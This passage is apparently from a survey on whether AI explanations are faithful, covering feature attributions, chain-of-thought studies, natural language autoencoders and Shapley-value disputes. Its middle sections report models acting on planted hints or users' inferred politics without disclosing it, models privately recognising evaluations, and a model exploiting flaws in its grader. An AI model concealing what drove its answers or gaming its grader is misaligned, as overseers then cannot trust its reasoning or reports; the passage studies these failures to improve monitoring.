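If x is an applicant's income and f(x) is the chance of getting a loan, a higher income would raise that chance under one of the first three models, leave it unchanged under another and lower it under the third. Income gets the same score in all three. The last model behaves exactly like the first for incomes near 1, but its score is 0, so a score of zero doesn't show that income has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention that Ruishan Liu and colleagues, studying who should be eligible for clinical trials, took scores close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival.

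The theorem extends this to any number of features. Choose an input, a feature and a range around the feature's value, then choose any two ways the output might behave within that range, such as rising and falling. Suppose someone tries to tell which of the two a model does by looking only at the feature's score. Let the specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and the sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Then

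specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on the score can guarantee more than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the chosen range, and that the class of models is flexible enough to do one thing inside the range and another outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. As in the table, changing a model far from the input can then give it any score without affecting its behavior nearby.

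This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered models of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the change in output between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and two other local techniques sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no technique did much better than guessing on images.

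The result concerns only how the output changes when someone changes a feature near its present value. It does not apply to some narrower questions. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. If the model is linear, all the common techniques recover its behaviour. Another option is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten pixels, provided there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change.

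The scores in the table are also accurate about the comparison with the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about nearby changes. Checking SHAP against integrated gradients wouldn't help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that techniques satisfying the usual conditions tend to produce similar scores, so the two may well agree on a score that doesn't answer the user's question.

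### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suspect that many researchers assume a given behaviour has only one correct explanation. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is too broad, because it would count the two accounts of the XOR network with p, q, r, s and t as incompatible, although each correctly describes a different layer.

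Descriptions can also differ in detail without conflicting. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a training program that someone might correctly describe as stochastic gradient descent or, more specifically, as Adam, one version of that method.

The case is harder when two explanations give different accounts of the same activations. Researchers should look for an exchange or a new input for which the two predict different results. If there is none, choosing between them may be like choosing between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention. These describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever suits the problem. A researcher could reasonably do the same, as long as they don't claim that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other.

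Simplicity can help to choose between explanations, but it often leaves several candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. The simplest explanation may also be slightly inaccurate. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one input. An algorithm that includes the exception matches the network exactly, while a simpler one leaves out the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for example if the network is part of a larger system that tends to correct such errors.

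Whether it matters that several explanations pass depends on how people use them. For steering a model, one explanation that reliably predicts the effects of changes is enough. But an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know every circuit that can produce it, because disabling one of 85 may leave another working. Someone who claims to have found the model's own algorithm should report how well rival algorithms scored with equally flexible translations, since a perfect score is weak evidence if the rivals also achieved it.

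## Explanations in words

Researchers have to turn a heatmap into a claim before they can test it, whereas a sentence such as "I chose C because copper conducts electricity" is already a claim. A language model can write a fluent explanation like this for any answer it gives, whether or not the explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training a model to write reasoning that leads to right answers does not require the reasoning to be an accurate report. Readers may still be inclined to believe an explanation that comes from the model it describes, because we usually assume that people know why they did something.

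Many researchers treat such text as an explanation anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

A model may give its reasons after answering, when they can no longer affect the answer. It may instead write a chain of thought before answering, which can affect the answer but may leave out other things that affected it. A second model may also describe the first model's activations in words.

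### Planting a reason

Researchers rarely know why a model gave an answer, so they introduce a reason for the model to give a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this approach well known. According to *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, an essay critical of this research, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

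In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. The hints in this line of research include a professor's opinion, worked examples that repeat the same answer choice, and hidden-looking metadata that contains an answer. According to Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hints they used in only a minority of cases.

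Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small language models. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", always naming an option the model had not chosen. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, so the hint very probably caused the switch. In at least 80% of these cases, an automatic judge found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. For two larger models, the figure was as low as 65% on one set of questions. These rates are rough, because the judge detected only 31% of the actual mentions, and only 36% of its reported mentions were real.

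The problem persists in models from 2026, but its size varies greatly. *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable When Being Unfaithful Requires …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how often models follow a hint without disclosing it and compares this with how often they give the same answer without a hint. With simple hints, the difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. Models followed complex hints little more often than they would have chosen those answers anyway.

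In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They planted a preference rather than an answer. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model can tell from a profile or old emails whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search.

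Their test is stricter than checking for a mention. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If a share F of answers match the preference, and the reasoning discloses the decision in a share D of those, then

undisclosed share = F × (1 − D)

If 60% of answers match and the reasoning discloses the decision in 40% of those, it leaves the decision undisclosed in the other 60%, so the undisclosed share is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of all answers. In all 15 models, D was lower when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 0.08 in GLM 5.2 and by 0.77 in one of the OLMo models. D was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference between tool and user in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because disclosure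 got worse for preferences in the user's message.

However, an answer can match a preference without being influenced by it. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so answers that ignored the user's preference and took a side would match half of the time. The observed rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no side when it saw no preference, but answers also vary from run to run. In some cases, the model may have been right not to disclose an influence, because there was none.

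### When an omission makes an explanation false

Suppose a model switches to C after the professor's remark and writes, "Copper conducts electricity, so the answer is C." If the argument about copper helped to produce the answer, the explanation is true but incomplete. A reader would still be wrong to conclude that the model would have chosen C without the remark. Whether leaving out the remark makes the explanation unfaithful depends on which of these claims the explanation is supposed to support.

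Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test often mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. To find out whether reasoning that omitted the hint still mattered, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. This changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also trained models to forget single reasoning steps. For one of the small models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

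Both tests are easier to pass than they sound. The reasoning often states the answer, so replacing all of it with dots may change the model's answer only because that deletes "the answer is C". In the other test, the whole chain counts as faithful if just one step influences the answer.

A more informative experiment separates two routes by which the hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it:

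direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose p is 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 40% with the hint alone and 35% with the new reasoning alone. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. A large direct effect means that the hint influences the answer without going through the written reasoning. An indirect effect means that the reasoning carries some of the influence, even if it never mentions the professor.

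For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. This is good evidence that the reasoning helped produce the answer. But the direct effect was often as large or larger, and an indirect effect can be misleading. The hint may have led the model to generate arguments in favour of C. Those arguments would then have contributed to the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the model generated them.

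Their remaining argument is weaker. They drew many samples and measured the chance that at least one of k explanations mentioned the hint. For the professor's hint, one model approached 90% at k = 16, which they take as a sign that single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, this chance rises with k for any model that ever mentions the hint. If each explanation did so independently with a probability of 13%, the chance for 16 explanations would be

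1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The same rise could therefore come from a model that always reasons about the hint but rarely writes it down, or from one that occasionally reports it honestly. It also doesn't help a user who reads only one explanation if another sample would have contained more information.

In earlier experiments, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the model didn't need the original steps to reach its answer, but it may still have used them when they were intact. Without them, it may have worked out the answer another way, just as a backup component can take over when researchers remove the main one.

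METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes a less demanding standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that a chain of thought may contain enough information for monitoring even if it leaves out some influences. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model needs for tasks that require planning or memory. The results with complex hints fit this view, since a model may be unable to use such a hint without writing out the steps.

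Gema and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning helps little in detecting whether a preference influenced its answer. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to judge whether a model had tailored its answer to a preference. Given both the answer and the reasoning, it ranked a tailored case above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning contributed only one or two percentage points of this when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool.

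### Predicting the model from its words

Counterfactual prediction can test both what an explanation includes and what it omits. Someone reads an explanation of one decision, predicts how the model will respond to changed inputs, and compares those predictions with the model's actual outputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and its explanation is that the applicant's income is too low. This suggests that a higher income could change the decision and that a different postcode would not. If no plausible increase in income changes the decision but a new postcode leads to approval, the explanation is wrong about income and omits the effect of the postcode.

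As in forward simulation, the predictions should beat those of someone who sees the inputs without the explanation. An explanation that leaks the original decision helps less in this test, because the altered input may lead to a different decision. The planted hint is a special case, in which the altered input is the same question without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues also ran this kind of test, using edited prompts, and descriptions of activations did not improve the predictions.

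The choice of edits matters, because an explanation that omits the postcode will look excellent if nobody changes the postcode. No edit would refute a vague explanation such as "I considered all the relevant factors", but it should earn no credit because it makes no testable prediction.

Some automatic versions of the test have a loophole. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) describes a version that inserts words into the input until the answer changes, then checks whether the new explanation contains the inserted word. If no insertion changes the answer, the explanation counts as faithful, so a model that ignored all the inserted words would get a perfect score whatever explanations it gave.

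### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words, without asking the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each autoencoder is built from two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at one layer for a single token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor estimates the original activations from this description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The score, as for sparse autoencoders, is the share of the variation in the activations that the pair reproduces, and the researchers' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

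This score doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

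The researchers report several kinds of evidence that the descriptions are informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

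They also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations were flagged, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Of 50 real coding conversations, 2 were flagged. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of flagged conversations or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried.

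But the descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. A description might name a particular Korean chronicle when the text is about Korean historical records in general. Such errors remained roughly as frequent throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for recurring themes, which are right more often than specific details are, and confirming them by other methods.

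A final test used the model from the 2025 blind audit, which exploits known flaws in the system that graded its answers. AI agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the same flaws and might have mentioned them from memory instead of reading them from the activations. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the grading system, which suggests that the activations contributed something. Where the information came from may not matter much for an audit, but it matters if someone quotes the text as a description of what the model was computing at that moment.

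### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activations. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not lower it. The score shows that the text identifies the activations, but not that it correctly explains what they do.

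Šekrst and Geld find support in one of the original experiments, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that wording close to the right subject helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with it.

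The objection is right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat a good reconstruction as proof. They checked their case studies by changing the model's activations, inspecting training data or using other techniques. The more serious problem is that such checks are least available where people most want to use the tool. In the tests for suspicion, for example, the measure moved as expected when prompts became more realistic, but it would have moved the same way if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is nevertheless subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

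Šekrst and Geld ask for an independent check that could refute the text. They would credit the text in proportion to the number of correct predictions it yields about the effects of altering the activations. They also want the part that identifies the activations reported separately from the part that explains them, and they would treat the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it passed such a check.

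To make this practical, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the explanatory clause, reconstructing both versions and steering the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. This could expose a clause that has no influence on the reconstruction or on the model, but it would be weaker evidence that a clause is accurate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, the model's choices changed, but Šekrst and Geld note that the edit may have inserted new content, much like an extra sentence in the prompt. If so, the experiment shows that the model responds to the idea of a penalty at that point, but not that the original activations represented a belief about rewards.

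### Naming what would prove the claim wrong

When a model gives reasons after answering, we can similarly ask whether the explanation draws on whatever produced the answer. Yeo and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much each token and layer contributed to the answer, did the same for the explanation, and calculated how similar the two patterns of contributions were. On a set of commonsense questions, the similarity for a mid-sized Gemma 2 model was 18 before it was trained to follow instructions and 39 afterward, where identical patterns would score 100. But an explanation can depend on the same tokens and layers as the answer and still misstate what they contributed.

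In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a stricter standard for claims that an explanation uses the cause of an answer. Under this standard, researchers must name the variable and decide in advance which result would count against the claim. They must also run a control that repeats the procedure with that variable's identity removed. If the control produces much the same effect, the evidence does not support the claim.

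The experiment varied the option named in the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. When the models were asked afterwards why they had chosen X, only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, so a few more might have mentioned the expert if they had been longer.

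The expert's opinion may influence an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal activations. One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. When the copied activations came from a run in which the expert had named a different option, the shift was 0.189, so almost all of the effect was independent of which option the expert had named.

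In another test, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activations that encoded the expert's choice with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on new questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the relevant direction moved the prediction for the explanation's first word only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice would have. Random directions with similar statistical properties had less effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the expert's choices scrambled. The resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, but the standard required this control to stay reliably below 50%.

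None of the three models met the standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it when Eftekharizadeh replaced the encoded choice with another instead of erasing it. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, and this larger change could account for the difference. Changing the expert's choice while keeping the answer fixed also makes an expert who agreed with the answer disagree with it, so the model may have responded to the disagreement rather than to the option named.

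Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that the explanations used the expert's choice. This caution is necessary because the sentence about the expert stays in the prompt while the model generates its explanation, so the model could still use that sentence directly after the activations at a single later position are edited.

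## True to the model, true to the data, true to the causes

A faithful explanation correctly describes a model, but people often want to learn something else from it, such as which patients are in danger or which genes to study. An explanation may be accurate about the function the model computes, the statistical associations in the data, or the causal process that produced those associations. It can be right about one or two of these and wrong about the rest.

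### Three claims about asthma

The pneumonia model that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The records contained this pattern because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with a history of asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

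| Target | Claim | True? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's function | Entering "asthma" lowers the predicted risk | Yes | Change the entry and rerun the model |
| Associations in the data | Patients with asthma died less often | Yes | Count the deaths in the records |
| The causal process | Asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous | No | Compare patients who receive the same treatment |

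Testing the model on held-out records would not show that the last claim is false, because those records contain the same pattern. The predictions would stay accurate for new patients too, as long as doctors kept sending people with asthma to intensive care. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would deny people with asthma the treatment that had made the predictions accurate.

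The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from ten pairs of features, so anyone can look up what asthma contributes. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a recorded result for a certain blood test also had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely order it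 for people who look healthy. Cancer raised the predicted risk, which makes medical sense. But all of these are terms in the same sum, and nothing in the model distinguishes causes from side effects of how doctors behave.

Because the model is readable, users can repair it by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A faithful explanation of the repaired model would contradict the records, in which patients with asthma did better, but it would be closer to the medical truth.

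### Dividing the credit

Feature attributions raise the same question about targets, and for one popular group of techniques it led to an open dispute. Shapley values, which SHAP computes or approximates, come from a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply the rule to a model, we reveal an input's features one at a time and record how much each changes the expected output. The result depends on the order, so we average over all possible orders:

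credit for feature i = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

The difficulty is that a model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so v(S) depends on how we fill them in. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two approaches:

- The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known values are.
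- The observational version draws them from cases that share the known values.

Suppose a model has two inputs but outputs only the first, so f = x₁. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the output when both equal 1. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the interventional version still uses the population average of x₁, which is 0. The observational version uses the average of x₁ among cases where x₂ is 1, which is 0.8 because the inputs are correlated.

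| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, and we can read the changes from the table. The interventional credits are

x₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
x₂: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the observational credits are

x₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
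x₂: ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The observational version gives 40% of the credit to an input that the model ignores, although the two versions would give the same scores if the features were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask researchers to report such choices along with their scores.

### Unused features and impossible inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the observational version is wrong as an account of a model. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but we can change the number without changing the object. The entered numbers cause the program's output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. To measure the influence of one number, we should therefore set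 it and draw the others from their usual distribution, as the interventional version does.

The word "interventional" can easily mislead here. The intervention is on the entry in the patient's record, not on the patient.

The dispute had practical consequences because the original SHAP proposal defined credit observationally but used the interventional calculation as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to match the observational definition more closely. Janzing and colleagues think this made the results worse, because they consider the interventional calculation the correct one.

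*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) makes a similar objection, using a linear model that predicts how diabetes progresses. The model uses only three of the ten available features, but the observational version also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who saw credit given to a protected attribute, such as race, might wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

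They also point out that the observational version is hard to calculate from real data. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same age, weight or blood pressure as a patient, knowing any one of these values identifies the patient and therefore the output. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives each feature the same score, whatever the model does. Researchers can avoid this by counting similar values as matches, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

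Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible inputs. It might combine one patient's pregnancy with another patient's male sex, for example. This matters because a model can behave strangely on such inputs without anyone noticing. Janzing and colleagues use an example in which x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and always equal. We can compare their model, f = x₁, with the model g = 11x₁ − 10x₂. Both output 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so they agree on every input that ever occurs. The credits for (1, 1) are:

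| Model | Interventional credit, x₁ and x₂ | Observational credit, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The interventional version correctly shows that f and g are different functions, which would matter a great deal if the inputs ever stopped being equal. But someone who will only see equal inputs may not care about the difference. The observational version can't distinguish the two models, because its credits depend only on the models' outputs on inputs that occur.

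### Loans, mortality and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right for every purpose, and that researchers should choose based on whether they want to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They support this with three experiments.

For the loans experiment, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending website would fail to repay. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with the population average, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional credit for a feature is

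weight × (value − average value)

which is exactly how much the output falls when someone replaces the value with the average. The model in the experiment is linear in the log odds of default, the quantity that Chen and colleagues measured. The result illustrates what interventional credit means, but it is hardly independent evidence in its favour. It also concerns only the lender's prediction. Changing a figure on an application may get someone a loan without making them any more likely to repay it.

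In the mortality experiment, Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. The interventional version assigned body mass index no credit, but the observational version assigned it some because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the credit for those features shrank. Adding an unused feature can therefore change the observational explanation even when the model stays the same.

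Chen and colleagues see a use for this. If a lender removes race from a model but keeps features correlated with it, the observational version may reveal that the predictions still vary with race. They acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations could also show this.

For the gene experiment, the researchers used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients but invented the patients' response to a drug. They defined the response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a model with Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. When they ranked the genes by average credit, both versions found the 40 genes more often than chance, but the observational version found more of them. If Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, the interventional version gives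 the right one no credit, whereas the observational version gives it a share.

Another way to share the credit is to train a different model. Elastic Net, a method related to Lasso, spreads the weight across correlated genes. With Elastic Net, the interventional version did about as well as the observational version had done with Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net model took seconds, while the observational calculation for Lasso took six hours.

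These results are little help in judging which version describes the Lasso model better, because the planted genes determine the drug response, not what the model learned. Chen and colleagues intend this, since a biologist cares about the genes rather than one particular model. But "true to the data" then covers both associations and causes. In the example with f = x₁, suppose x₁ and x₂ are genes and only x₁ affects the response. The observational version still gives x₂ 40% of the credit. Its scores are a reasonable way to choose genes to test in the laboratory, but a high score is not evidence that a particular gene is a cause.

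### A useful feature with no information about the answer

In the mortality model, a feature received credit even though the model didn't use it. A model can also depend heavily on a feature that has no association with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very simple example. The target is Y, and X₂ is independent of it. The other feature mixes the two:

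X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. Suppose, for example, that Y and X₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Y | X₂ | X₁ | Output, X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

By itself, X₂ is useless for predicting Y. But when X₁ is 0, Y could be 1 or −1, and X₂ shows which. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

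*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in medicine. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, and a substance in the blood indicates it, but the substance's normal level differs between the sexes. A model given the patient's sex can correct for this difference and diagnose the disease more accurately. A doctor who learns that sex is an important input to the model might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

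A faithful explanation has to give X₂ credit, because raising X₂ by 1 while leaving X₁ alone raises the output by 1, just as raising X₁ alone does. For the case in the table's first row, the interventional Shapley values are 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so the suppressor gets all the credit. The observational values are 0.5 each, so that version isn't reliably true to the associations in the data either. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove for a similar example with random noise that both versions credit the suppressor, as do gradients, integrated gradients and several other popular techniques.

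Ablation leads to the same conclusion. If we replace X₂ with its average, 0, the model outputs X₁ alone. Its prediction is then no better than chance in the two cases where X₁ is 0, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Retraining without X₂ would not help, because no model can do better than 75% with X₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues criticise ablation-based tests of faithfulness because a technique that gives X₂ a high score will pass, and a user may take this as confirmation that X₂ is related to Y.

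The ablation correctly shows that the model depends on X₂, but it can't show why. In another population, X₁ and X₂ might be independent and each contribute to the target, so that Y = X₁ + X₂. The best model would be the same function with the same weights, but X₂ would now be informative about Y. No experiment on the model alone can distinguish these two situations. As Haufe and colleagues argue, the distribution of the data determines whether a weight collects information or removes noise.

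Changing X₂ in the world has a different effect from changing the number entered for it. If X₂ itself rises by 1, X₁ falls by 1, because X₁ = Y − X₂, so the sum and the output stay the same. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a feature and the number someone enters for it, which explains why these results don't conflict.

### When breakfast seems to prevent diabetes

A suppressor can also make a harmless or harmful thing look protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor testing for diabetes in patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Blood glucose rises by 0.4 units for every gram of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 units if the patient has diabetes:

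glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A patient has a glucose reading of 129. If the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, breakfast accounts for most of the rise, and the probability is about 0.03%. For a given reading, higher carbohydrate intake therefore implies a lower probability of diabetes, although breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has the disease. The observational version shows high intake as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could easily mistake for a health benefit.

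Martin and Haufe propose a version that uses causal knowledge. To score a feature, they treat that feature as observed and the others as set by intervention. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 129 directly, the reading would no longer be evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets no credit. Glucose keeps its credit, and its score still takes breakfast into account.

The method requires a diagram of which features cause which, and researchers often don't have one. It also scores features by how they relate to the patient's actual condition, not to a given model's output. It can therefore correct a false belief about diabetes, but it can't replace a faithful explanation of a model already in use.

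### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. A technique has the statistical association property if this always holds for its scores:

if feature Xⱼ receives importance, then Xⱼ and Y are not independent

Techniques that give credit to X₂ in the example lack this property. Pattern has it in this case, because it scores each feature of a linear model by the feature's covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. The covariance here is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

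Haufe and colleagues argue that many common uses of explanations require this property, so being faithful to the model is not enough for them:

- In diagnosing a model, an expert who sees a high score on an irrelevant feature might reject a sound model. A high score on a protected attribute might only mean that the model is removing its influence from another feature.
- In scientific discovery, a researcher might pursue a feature that has no connection with the disease.
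- In choosing an intervention, someone might try to change Y by changing X₂, which would have no effect.

Changing X₁ would not affect Y either, because X₁ is a consequence of Y. But X₁ is associated with Y, so even a technique with the property may identify X₁ as a target for intervention. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

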